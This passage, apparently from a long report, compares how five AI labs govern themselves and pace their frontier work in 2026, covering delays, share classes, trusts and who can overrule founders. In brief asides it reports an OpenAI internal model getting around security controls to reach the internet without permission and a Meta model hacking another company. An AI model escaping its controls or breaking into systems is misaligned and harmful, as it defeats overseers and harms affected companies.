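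The labs have acted differently since then. OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got around security controls and reached the internet without permission. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models on 29 November. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Altman and Brockman proposed limits the next day on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. Meta's chief scientist had signed the July letter, and Musk had endorsed Amodei's essay, but neither act committed their companies to anything.

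### What Anthropic does alone

In the second part of the essay, Amodei proposed a federal law and listed what Anthropic was already doing. The proposal and the list address mostly the same topics, but he wants the law to require more than Anthropic was doing.

| | Anthropic alone | Proposed law |
|---|---|---|
| New model used to improve the next | After 14 days | After 60 to 90 days at first, longer if an agency decides |
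| Training of the next model | At least six weeks late | Blocked if safety has not kept up with capability |
| Release | General release of new frontier models paused until misuse filters improve | Government or licensed testers can block it |
| Outside evaluators | Inside the company | Inside every frontier developer |

*Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes the aim of the delay as letting safety measures keep up with development. Anthropic had also moved dozens of technical staff from building models to alignment, security and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. It had found and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its own systems. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that he would extend it if he wasn't satisfied by January.

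The six-week delay is probably the biggest sacrifice. Amodei called it "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If the gap is three months, six weeks is almost half of it. A company that only wanted to look careful could have done so with a smaller sacrifice.

The 14-day wait is more modest, and Amodei says he may lengthen it. It is a response to recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better models, which then help build even better ones. METR, which supplies Anthropic's outside evaluators, found in November that the company's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026).

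The mathematician Olle Häggström is scathing about the 14-day wait. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) supposes that AI escapes human control after six more generations, and that each wait delays everything by its full length. Six 14-day waits would then gain humanity 84 days. Gaining a year would take about 26 such waits, one per generation. On the same assumptions, the 60 to 90 day wait that Amodei wants in law would gain 360 to 540 days over six generations.

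Even 84 days overstates the delay, because Anthropic's researchers can keep using the previous model while they wait. Suppose the previous model doubles the speed of their work and the new one multiplies it by 2.5. In 14 days with the old model, they do what would take 11.2 days with the new one, so they lose less than three days by waiting. If the new model multiplied their speed by six, they would lose more than nine. The rule therefore slows their work most when a new model helps far more than the last one, which is the case Amodei fears.

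Investors did not seem to mind the delay. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. The delay may not have caused the rise, because the shares had fallen below their offer price the week before and rumours were circulating that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption. Nor does the rise show that Amodei expected the delay to do Anthropic no harm. But anyone who argues that a listed company can't slow down because its shareholders would punish it has to account for the rise.

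### Who should set the pace?

Some of Amodei's critics disagree with the pace, and others don't think he should be the one to set it. Karpf accepts that Amodei is sincere but argues that his proposals all benefit Anthropic and that he can revise them whenever they hinder the company. Amodei cites bank supervisors as a precedent for his evaluators, but supervisors work inside banks because the government requires it and can impose fines. Karpf says that without such force, companies capture the people meant to oversee them. He would rather see regulators enforce existing law more aggressively, and notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay going public.

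Karpf goes too far in claiming that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself. On the day the September essay came out, Anthropic's head of public policy, Sarah Heck, called for a national law that could block unsafe models. In November Amodei added that federal law should set minimum standards that states could exceed, and that complying with it should not protect companies from lawsuits. Mowshowitz, who is usually hard on these essays, strongly agrees with him on both points. Karpf's complaint that Anthropic has too much say over the rules is harder to answer, since the most detailed draft now comes from its chief executive.

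The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya charged more bluntly that Amodei was arguing to "concentrate enormous technological and economic power with Anthropic". If every lab slows down together, the leader keeps its lead, and Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would not sacrifice commercial advantage. Palihapitiya's charge explains the parts of the plan that depend on others well, but not why Anthropic would delay its own model while OpenAI and Google were free to continue. The proposed law would also apply to the leader first, because its models are the first to reach any threshold.

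Häggström makes the opposite objection. He thinks that anybody on track to destroy the world should unconditionally take every chance to delay it, and that waiting for OpenAI before adopting the longer period is indefensible. He supports SURA, short for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". Scott Alexander, a widely read blogger on AI risk, has argued against SURA, while Mowshowitz and Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, have criticised Alexander's argument.

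The main question is whether a lab that stops alone postpones the danger or just lets another company cause it. Anthropic argued in February that the least careful developers would then set the pace, which is a serious reason not to stop for good but a much weaker one against a short delay. A company with a three-month lead would still be ahead after waiting 60 days, and it would know whether anyone else will wait too. If nobody did, the lead would run out after a generation or two, but Anthropic could then go back to 14 days.

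### "Not a safe AI company"

The broadest criticism came on 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". Its main charge is that Anthropic warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). The organisers also cited the promise Anthropic dropped in February. Judea Pearl, Steven Pinker and Max Tegmark signed the statement, and the Center counted more than 1,000 signatories by 24 November. Nolan reports that more than 100 people protested outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day of the listing, and that Coxon spoke to them.

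The signatories included both people who want AI to develop faster and people who want to ban parts of it. They could agree that Anthropic's conduct doesn't match its warnings, but they would presumably give it opposite advice. The charge could also be true even if Anthropic is the most careful of the five companies, since the most careful company in a dangerous industry may still be unsafe.

Amodei's second essay appeared twelve days later and reads as an answer, though he doesn't present it as one. He denies that the race to the top means "rushing to build safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI". He argues that the size of the risk depends on how people build AI, so a company that builds it carefully can lower the risk for everyone. He admits to many mistakes but thinks the record supports the strategy.

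Unlike the protesters, Amodei distinguishes between degrees of AI self-improvement. He writes that AI has for years helped with routine work such as filtering data, and that at the other extreme a model might build its successor without any human understanding what it did. He thinks it would be dangerous and ill-advised for any company to go that far. Anthropic is somewhere in between, and Constantin reports that, by Anthropic's own threshold, AI is already dramatically speeding up the company's research. Whether Anthropic is racing towards what it warns against therefore depends on how much of the range between these extremes is safe, and Amodei's waiting periods are a rough guess at that.

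### Learning, drift or persistence?

The table separates what Anthropic believed, how it planned to act on those beliefs and what limits it accepted.

| Date | Belief | Strategy | Commitment | Evidence Anthropic gave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Same | Same | Tighter: pause if safeguards lag | Expected dangers of stronger models |
| February 2026 | Less hope that others will follow | Same | Looser: no promise to pause alone | No consensus on risk, political climate |
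| June and July 2026 | AI may soon build its successors | Adds a call for shared brakes | Same on pausing | Its own coding data |
| September 2026 | Extra time is now useful | Race to the top, at a slower pace | Tighter: evaluators inside | Faster progress, Hugging Face attack |
| November 2026 | Same | Same | Tighter, but as experiments | Self-improvement getting closer |

Anthropic changed its commitments most often, sometimes strengthening them and sometimes weakening them. It added a slower pace and an appeal to governments to its strategy, but kept the core through every revision. It also kept its belief that democracies must stay ahead, which it repeats in an essay on how AI competition with China might look in 2028.

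The argument that Anthropic has learned rests on what it did in September. Amodei explained what had happened over the summer, and within three months of it the company had moved its senior engineers off its main product, which a company unable to take in bad news would not have done. But all the evidence he cites is about how soon the danger will arrive, not whether Anthropic's presence at the frontier brings it closer, which would count against the founding thesis. He mentions that possibility as a tension to manage, and says that the track record validates the strategy without explaining what a bad record would have looked like.

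The evidence that Anthropic has drifted from its founding strategy is that in February, shortly before raising a great deal of money, it gave up its most inconvenient promise. But at about the same time, it kept its contractual limits on military use despite pressure from the Defense Department. A company motivated only by money would probably have given up both. Of the two commitments, Anthropic dropped only the one that threatened its place at the frontier, which looks more like persistence in its founding strategy than drift.

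The November steps fit all three readings, partly because Amodei calls them experiments and can end them without breaking his word. January should be more informative, because if the safety work isn't finished by then and OpenAI or Google has released something better, Anthropic will have to choose between extending the delay and staying at the frontier.

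## Do labs with different founders and owners behave differently?

Anthropic's founding thesis can explain why it dropped its promise to pause, but so can ordinary competition, since any company would be reluctant to fall behind. Comparing Anthropic with labs whose founders held different beliefs can help separate the two explanations.

If founders' imprinting matters more than competition, labs with different founding theses should keep behaving differently under the same pressure. Those differences should match what the founders said at the start and outlast a change of leader. If competition matters more, the labs should become more alike soon after the pressure arrives, whatever their founders believed. Expensive choices are a better test than cheap ones, because a company can publish a safety document it doesn't believe.

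A third possibility is that a founder who holds most of the votes changes their mind, and the company's conduct quickly changes to match. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI are useful cases because DeepMind's founders sold their company, while Zuckerberg and Musk kept control of theirs.

### DeepMind and its owner

In 2014, DeepMind's founders asked for an ethics board to decide how Google could use the lab's research, according to an Ars Technica report reproduced in Afflictor's *An Ethics Board Will Have The Authority*. This was a lot of power for a company with 50 to 75 employees to request. DeepMind declined to reveal who sat on the board, and there is no public record of the board stopping a Google product.

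The founders kept worrying about ownership long after the last sign of the board's activity. DeepMind's managers spent years negotiating with Google for an independent legal structure like a nonprofit's, because they thought a single company shouldn't control powerful AI. Fudzilla's *Google calls off Deepmind talks* (2021) reports that Google ended the negotiations without agreeing. Seven years after the sale, DeepMind's leaders still held a belief that their owner didn't share. That is good evidence that founding beliefs persist, but it also shows that they have little effect on a company's structure when somebody else owns it.

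Competition probably doesn't explain Google's refusal, which came more than a year before ChatGPT. But it does explain why Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain to speed up its work in April 2023, less than five months after ChatGPT's release. The merger ended the campaign for autonomy, although Hassabis got to run a much larger lab.

In February 2025, Google removed from its AI principles a promise not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms. It had made the promise in 2018, after employees protested against a Pentagon project to analyse drone footage. Hassabis, who had said that the 2014 sale would keep DeepMind's technology out of military hands, co-wrote the post explaining the new principles. The post cited a global competition for AI leadership and argued that democracies should lead, much as Amodei does.

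Hassabis may have sincerely changed his mind. Since the original promise, Russia had invaded Ukraine and many people in the industry had become more willing to work with militaries. But as a Google executive, he would have had to defend the new principles whatever he believed, so his signature is weak evidence of his views.

*Google's DeepMind is having an identity crisis* (Nolan, 2026) reports that when Hassabis became chair in August 2026, some engineers feared that the barrier between DeepMind and Google was breaking down and that power was moving from London to California. Google disputed this and said that DeepMind would keep its research autonomy. At the time, Google's best released model trailed those of all four American rivals, and a stronger one had missed three release dates. Google reorganised the lab while behind its rivals, as it had in 2023.

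### Meta's two reversals

Zuckerberg never shared the other founders' fear of AI. In 2017 he called people who promoted doomsday scenarios "pretty irresponsible", and Musk replied that Zuckerberg's understanding of the subject was limited. From 2023 Meta gave away the weights of its Llama models, which are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who has the weights can run the model, alter it and remove its safeguards, and the developer can't take the weights back once they are released.

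In July 2024 Meta released Llama 3.1 405B. In *Open Source AI is the Path Forward*, Zuckerberg (2024) called it the first open model at the frontier and made two arguments for open release, both quoted in Tech Edition (2025). On safety, he wrote that if everybody has similar models, governments and large institutions can use their greater computing power to keep bad actors in check. On business, he wrote that because AI is so competitive, giving away one model does not give away much of an advantage over the next best one.

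Meta changed course twice within about a year:

- In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source", as Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’*, reported.
- On 8 April 2026 the company announced the first of a new family of models in Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* and kept its weights private. TechTarget's *Zuckerberg's manifesto* describes Meta as having seemingly abandoned open models at this point.
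- On 10 August it released the weights of Muse Glimmer, a small model that runs on a personal computer, and promised those of a larger one.
- On 15 October it kept the promise with Muse Spark Open, the open version of a model it already sold.

The return to openness was only partial (Chen, 2026, *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions*). According to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), the model received additional safety training and its licence limits commercial use. The same week, Meta launched a stronger model, Muse Wonder, and kept it closed. *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, gave security and performance as the reasons.

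Zuckerberg announced the second reversal in a 6,500-word essay four months after the first closed Muse model. DeepMind's managers had asked their owner for a different change for years without getting it. A founder with control can evidently move a company very fast, as Kim and Kim's research on start-ups would suggest. It is unclear whether this was course correction, because Zuckerberg didn't say what Meta had learned between April and August, only that it could resume releasing open models now that its new AI division was "up and running".

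Commercial reasons explain the timing better. ABC News' *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes open-source approach on AI as Meta releases latest model* (2026) notes that Meta had struggled to keep up with rivals that kept their models closed, which was a reason to try closing its own. Meanwhile, Chinese companies had taken over the market for open models. In *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, Lambert (2026) reckons that without Muse Spark Open and one other new American model, more than 20 Chinese open models would have been better than the best Western one. A company in Meta's position gives up little by releasing its second-best model and may win back many developers.

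In the essay *The Future is for Everyone*, Zuckerberg still held that spreading AI widely was the way to keep it safe, as he had in 2024. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) quotes him as saying he is more worried about centralisation "than I am about any of the specific risks others are talking about". Within about two years, Meta's strategy had included open models, closed models and a mixture of the two, while his stated belief stayed the same.

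### A different fear, the same race

Zuckerberg writes that he can't understand why people who expect AI to make most of humanity irrelevant "would rush to build that future". But his own plan is nearly the same. He thinks superintelligence is coming, that the values of whoever leads will determine who holds power, and that Meta should therefore help lead. He calls a two-month advantage "incredibly valuable" and warns that a policy delaying American releases by even a month could put the country's lead at risk.

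Zuckerberg goes further than Amodei on self-improving AI. He argues that any lab which doesn't let its AI direct a substantial amount of computing power towards improving itself will fall behind, so Meta and others need enough computing power to keep up in self-improvement while using most of it to serve people. He accepts that labs should coordinate if such a system shows signs of harmful behaviour, and that a long lead could justify taking more time. Chan and Ortutay (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*, point out that a Meta model had hacked another company only days earlier.

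Meta is the best evidence in the comparison for the competition theory. It had no founding thesis about AI, and its founder thinks the usual fears are exaggerated, yet it races like the other labs and gives a similar justification. If founders who disagree about the danger all conclude that they must be at the frontier, their beliefs about the danger probably have little influence on that conclusion.

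The evidence would be even stronger if Meta needed revenue from AI. Anthropic has to sell access to its models to pay for its chips, but Zuckerberg argued in 2024 that selling access was not Meta's business. Advertising pays for Meta's AI, as it pays for much of Google's. A founder who controls a company with that income could stay out of the race for years without bankrupting it. The comparison can't show whether Meta is racing because it fears rivals will control the next platform, which would still be competitive pressure, or because Zuckerberg wants to build superintelligence.

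### xAI and its mergers

Musk registered a company called X.AI in Nevada in March 2023, with himself as its only director (Sriram, Mehta and colleagues, 2023). In the same month he signed the open letter asking labs to pause for six months (Kahn, *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*, 2023). He announced xAI before the six months would have ended.

In principle, someone can want a pause that binds everyone and also plan to compete if it doesn't happen. Musk plainly expected that it wouldn't happen. Mollman (2023) quotes him as saying he "didn't think anyone would actually agree" to it. In terms of the two-lab game, he thought the chance of his rivals pacing was close to zero, and he then started another lab to compete with them.

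xAI did start with some signs of a safety mission. Its adviser was Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, which later organised the statement against Anthropic. It was also a benefit corporation. Under Nevada law, according to The Decoder, that obliged it to have an outsider assess its effect on society every year and to publish a report. MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada* reports that xAI gave up this status in May 2024, while Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its own public mission. The legal form had lasted about fourteen months, so if founding left an imprint on xAI, it wasn't there.

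In March 2025, Musk merged xAI with X, his social network, and on 2 February 2026 his rocket company, SpaceX, bought the combined company. According to *Gibson Dunn, Sullivan & Cromwell Lead SpaceX, XAI Merger* (Berg, 2026), Musk said the purpose was to put data centres in space. Bloomberg's *Musk’s SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026) gives another reason, that xAI had billions of dollars of debt and little revenue.

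SpaceX raised $75 billion when it listed its shares in June. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a dual-class structure in which Class B shares carry ten votes each and their holders alone elect a majority of the directors. The listing hardly reduced Musk's control, since he held 85.1% of the votes before it (Axios, *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out*, 2026) and about 82.4% after it (Fortune, 2026).

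The mergers made it harder for anyone else to influence xAI. Lenders to an indebted start-up can demand changes, but xAI now has a parent that can pay its bills. A shareholder who thinks the lab is reckless can protest only by selling a stake that also includes the rocket and satellite businesses. The staff did not provide much of a counterweight either. Bloomberg's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026) reports a shareholder group's complaint that SpaceX had failed to tell investors about an exodus of xAI's co-founders after the deal.

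Another merger may come soon. In October the boards of SpaceX and Tesla set up committees to explore one (Dow, 2026, *Tesla and SpaceX take first step towards merger, would dilute all shareholders*). Parekh estimates that Musk, who has 84% of the votes at SpaceX but only 20% at Tesla, would have about 74% in the combined company if the ten-vote shares carried over. Legal experts told The Business Times (2026, *Elon Musk’s next move may be a megamerger of SpaceX and Tesla*) that shareholders who objected could do little about the merger.

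Musk's SpaceX also has a contract to supply Anthropic with computing power for $1.25 billion a month, or $15 billion a year. SpaceX's total revenue in 2025 was $18.7 billion. Musk founded xAI because he distrusted the existing labs, and he now makes money by helping one of them train its models. Competition alone wouldn't predict this either, since the deal helps a rival. The simplest explanation is that SpaceX had spare chips and needed the revenue.

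### Four choices at five labs

The table compares what the labs have done on four matters that outsiders can observe.

| Lab | Model weights | First safety framework | Military work | Terms for stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Closed | September 2023 | Pentagon contract, July 2025; refused to drop two limits, 2026 | Promised to pause, 2023; dropped the unilateral promise, February 2026 |
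| OpenAI | Best closed; smaller models open, August 2025 | December 2023 | Ended general ban, January 2024; Pentagon contract, June 2025 | Pause development at "critical" risk |
| Google DeepMind | Best closed; smaller models open, February 2024 | May 2024 | Ended weapons pledge, February 2025; Pentagon contract, July 2025 | Safeguards may depend on what other developers do, February 2025 |
| Meta | Open from 2023; best closed since April 2026 | February 2025 | Opened Llama to American defence agencies, November 2024 | Stop development at "critical" risk, February 2025 |
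| xAI | Best closed; older models open, March 2024 | Draft, February 2025 | Pentagon contract, July 2025 | May shut a system down in an emergency, 2025 |

The labs' policies have converged most on whether to release model weights. In 2024 Meta released the weights of its best model, but by the end of 2026 all five companies kept those of their best models private, though four also released weaker models. Competition explains this pattern well, because a lab that can charge for its best model loses money by giving it away. Safety would also be a reason to withhold the most capable models, so the founders who fear AI and the one who mostly doesn't could have reached the same policy for different reasons.

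All five also have safety frameworks, but probably as much because of governments as because of each other. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, all five companies promised to publish one before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Meta and xAI did so just before the deadline. All five also promised in Seoul not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below their own thresholds. That is close to a commitment to pause, and Meta made it alongside labs whose founders had worried about AI for a decade.

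The order in which the frameworks appeared fits imprinting better. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, whose founders started out worried about AI, published before the deadline required it, and Meta published seventeen months after Anthropic. xAI is an exception, because Musk had warned about AI longer and more loudly than most of those founders, yet his lab was among the last to publish. Founders' fears seem to predict what they say about AI better than they predict what their companies do.

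The labs' policies on military work converged within about eighteen months. OpenAI and Google dropped general restrictions, Meta changed its terms to allow use by defence agencies, and by July 2025 four of the five labs had Pentagon contracts worth up to $200 million each. A single large customer brought this about, with some help from the argument that democracies must lead in AI.

The main exception came in 2026, when Anthropic refused to drop its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department within days and said it had kept similar limits. The two companies have nearly the same founding thesis, so the thesis can't explain the difference. The character of their current leaders might explain it, as might each company's wish to look different from the other.

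The labs also differ on slowing down. Anthropic and OpenAI each delayed training new models in the autumn of 2026, while Zuckerberg had argued in August against any policy that would delay releases by a month. Musk and Hassabis endorsed Amodei's call to slow down, but neither of their companies announced a delay. Neither the fears that motivated a lab's founding nor the present danger from its models fully explains this split. OpenAI delayed training after its own models had escaped their controls, but a Meta model had also broken into another company's systems.

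### Too few labs, too closely related

With only five companies, coincidences are easy to find. Suppose exactly two labs adopt some practice and chance alone decides which two. There are ten possible pairs, so a theory has a one in ten chance of predicting the right pair. Someone who checks four such practices has about a 34% chance of finding at least one match, even if the theory has no predictive value.

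The companies aren't independent cases either. People from OpenAI started two of the others, and researchers often move among all five. Nolan reported that in one week of June 2026, Google lost a leader of its Gemini models to OpenAI and one of the inventors of its protein-folding system to Anthropic. Two labs may therefore behave alike because they faced the same pressure or because the same people worked at both.

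Labs that differ in their founding beliefs also differ in their owners and sources of money, and nobody can vary one of these while holding the others fixed. Meta is the only lab without a founding thesis about AI, and also the only one whose controlling founder can fund it from a vast advertising business. Google has an advertising business too, but no controlling founder is in charge of its lab. xAI has a controlling founder but no such advertising profits.

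A more basic problem is that the comparison includes only companies that train models at or near the frontier, so we should expect all five to race. A founder who concluded that a careful company should stay well behind, or shouldn't build models at all, would have started something else, perhaps an evaluator like METR. Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence said when it started in 2024 that it would release no product until it had built a safe superintelligence. Founders' beliefs may have their largest effect on who enters the race, which we can't measure by comparing only those who entered.

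## Who can overrule the founders today?

Zuckerberg and Musk hold most of the votes at their companies, and DeepMind's founders gave up control when they sold to Google. Control is less clear at Anthropic and OpenAI. Each has a separate body, set up to look after the mission, that can replace directors, and the directors can replace the chief executive. Neither body has used this power against a founder under the present rules, which date from 2025 and 2026.

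### Anthropic's five classes of shares

Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026. Its stock has five classes, according to its prospectus, the document a company files before it sells shares to the public.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and others | One per share, 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
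| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |

The founders' control comes from the single Class F share, which Anthropic can't dilute by issuing more stock. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that each founder also owns about 240 million Class A shares. Together, the founders' Class A shares make up roughly a tenth of the company. All seven have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would leave them with about 2% of Anthropic but still a majority of the votes.

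The founders decide by majority how to cast the Class F votes. If they can't agree, those votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. Outside shareholders can decide a general vote only in that case. For example, if the founders are deadlocked over a proposal that 70% of Class A votes support, 70% of the Class F votes also go to the proposal, and it passes.

Founder control ends once fewer than three of the seven founders have been left in the founders' company for 90 days. Five would have to leave, and until then very few people might be in charge. For example, if four left, any two of the remaining three could direct 50.1% of the votes.

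After that, ordinary shareholders would elect the directors whom the trust doesn't choose. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the board would then become staggered, with directors in three groups serving three-year terms. Companies once used staggered boards to fend off hostile takeovers, but most large American companies have since abandoned them. Only about a third of the seats would come up each year, so shareholders who wanted a different strategy would need several years to change the board. Even then, they couldn't win a majority, because the trust would still choose most of the directors.

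### The trust and its trustees

The Long-Term Benefit Trust has five seats, and its trustees may not have a financial stake in Anthropic. One seat was empty when the company listed. Neil Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, chairs the trust. The others are Richard Fontaine, head of a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist.

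According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), existing trustees choose new ones by majority vote after notifying a committee of Anthropic's board. Trustees serve one-year terms and can be reappointed any number of times. The simplest way to remove a trustee is presumably for the others not to renew the term.

The founders have no vote on new trustees, but they helped choose the first ones, and Daniela Amodei sits on the committee that is notified of appointments. Kevin Frazier, who directs an AI law programme at the University of Texas, calls the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals" in an interview for *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026).

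*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that, according to the prospectus, Anthropic's trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. They can give advice and choose directors who do have that authority.

### Who can overrule the trust?

The trust's designers described its original amendment rules in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. The trustees could amend the arrangement with the shareholders or, until the trust gained the right to elect most of the board, with the directors. A supermajority of shareholders, set well above half of the votes, could also amend it without the trustees. The designers called this a failsafe for investors, and the share of votes required was to grow as Anthropic's technology became more powerful.

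Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, call the failsafe a "kill switch" because investors could use it to end the trust and remove its directors. They wrote in May, before the founders received their special share. If votes on the failsafe are counted as in other shareholder decisions, investors can no longer use it without the founders, because all other shareholders together have at most 49.9% of the vote.

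The founders may have gained a power that investors lost. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust, which would turn a protection for investors into one for insiders. Stokel-Walker reports only that changes to the structure need substantial agreement from several parties.

Secrecy made these terms hard to assess before the listing. In *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), the pseudonymous author loops found nothing in the company's charter that let shareholders override the trust, and inferred that the mechanism must be in the trust's own agreement, which Anthropic had not published. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) also complained about the secrecy two weeks later, while executives were courting investors.

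### Replacing Amodei

In an American company the board normally appoints the chief executive, so the trustees can't dismiss Amodei directly. Four of the seven directors would have to vote to dismiss him. The four whom the trust elects could do this together, even if both Amodeis and the remaining director voted against them. If one of the four sided with Amodei, the vote would fail, but the trustees could replace that director and have the board vote again. With four trustees in office, three would presumably be enough to replace a director.

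The trust has less control over the board than its majority suggests. Zinner notes that filling one of its four seats requires additional approval, so the trustees may be able to fill only three of the seven board seats freely. They have also left seats empty. One of their directors resigned in May 2026, and loops found in October that they had not appointed a replacement. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders. The charter at the time let the chief executive, Amodei, break ties unless he had a conflict of interest, which gave him the deciding vote on most questions. He would have had a conflict in a vote on his own dismissal, but a tied motion fails anyway.

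The founders' special share elects only three directors, so they couldn't use it to block Amodei's dismissal. It would probably keep him on the board, though, where his successor would have to work with him. If Mowshowitz is right, the founders could also retaliate, with the employees' support, by stripping the trust of its power. Anthropic's staff might be able to get Amodei back by voting, as OpenAI's staff got Altman back by threatening to resign.

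### Dropping another safety promise at Anthropic

Management would normally start this decision. Under the October 2024 edition of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy proposed changes, and the board approved them after consulting the trust. Other promises have less protection. Amodei alone could end the 14-day wait he announced in November. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement for management to defer to the board on whether to release a dangerous model.

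Four directors could order management to keep a promise or restore one it had dropped. The trust appointed both members of the board's safety and risk committee: Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. If the directors did nothing, the trustees could replace them.

Outside shareholders could do very little. The founders could vote down any resolution. Shareholders who together hold at least $2 million of stock could sue the directors for neglecting the public benefit, but they would probably lose.

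The trust gained its right to elect four directors in February 2026, the same month that Anthropic dropped its promise to pause even if other developers didn't. If the trustees or their directors objected, they didn't do so publicly. They may have accepted the founders' reasons, but outsiders can't tell whether they agreed with management or were afraid to challenge it.

The founders get their way if nobody acts, because the trust's directors need four votes either to dismiss a chief executive or to keep a promise that management wants to drop.

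### OpenAI after its recapitalisation

OpenAI's founders have no special share. In October 2025 the company recapitalised, changing who owned its business and on what terms. Its nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of OpenAI Group, a new public benefit corporation. That stake was then worth about $130 billion. According to Neowin's *OpenAI cements new corporate structure for long-term AGI mission*, the foundation will receive more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years.

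The foundation also gave up a larger share of potential profits. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* explains that the new terms removed the 2019 cap on investors' returns, which benefited the investors and employees who then owned around 47% of the company. If OpenAI became as profitable as its founders once imagined, the foundation would share the gains with these shareholders instead of receiving nearly all of the money.

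The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities, could have challenged the deal in court. They agreed not to oppose it in return for conditions, some of which California recorded in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). The main ones are:

- The foundation appoints the company's directors.
- When the company's directors decide questions of safety and security, they may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests.
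- The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require changes to safety procedures and halt the release of a model, even one that meets the company's own safety thresholds.
- Within a year, at least two of the foundation's directors, including the chair of that committee, must not sit on the company's board.
- OpenAI must give the attorneys general notice before it weakens the foundation's control.

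*The end of OpenAI's nonprofit era* adds that the notice period is 21 days. The foundation's directors must also report to the attorneys general twice a year, and the company's senior staff must do so four times a year. The attorneys general have reserved the right to go to court if OpenAI breaks the terms.

These terms are stricter than Anthropic's. OpenAI's directors may not consider shareholders' interests when they decide about safety, while Anthropic's must balance those interests against safety. Anthropic was also never a charity, so no attorney general has obtained comparable promises from it.

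### Replacing Altman

A majority of OpenAI Group's board can dismiss Altman, and if it won't, the foundation can replace the company's directors. But the two boards have mostly the same members. Transformer described them in 2025 as virtually identical. The exception was Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who chairs the safety committee and sits only on the foundation's board.

The boards have separated a little since then. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who once worked at OpenAI, to its board and safety committee. He is a non-voting observer on the company's board. Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists among the state's conditions a second foundation director who is not on the company's board, and Christiano's appointment met that condition about a month before the deadline. But two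 other new directors, the bankers David Vélez and Robin Vince, joined both boards.

There is a case for overlap between the two boards, because directors who never attend the company's meetings would have to rely on what its managers chose to tell them. Making Christiano an observer is a sensible compromise. But people who sit on both boards also help run a business whose success they can measure every quarter. Ellen Aprill, who studies nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that for them "it’s hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits."

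Published accounts disagree about whether anyone besides the foundation can remove the company's directors. JD Supra's *CA and DE AGs Secure Safety and Oversight Commitments* describes the foundation's right to appoint and remove them as exclusive. Not For Private Gain says that only the foundation can appoint them, but that others can also remove them. If Not For Private Gain is right, investors might be able to remove directors who had dismissed Altman, although the foundation would choose their successors.

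The new terms also don't remove the threat of mass resignation that defeated the board in November 2023. A foundation with a valuable stake might be even more reluctant to risk resignations, since its wealth would fall with the company's value.

### Dropping a safety promise at OpenAI

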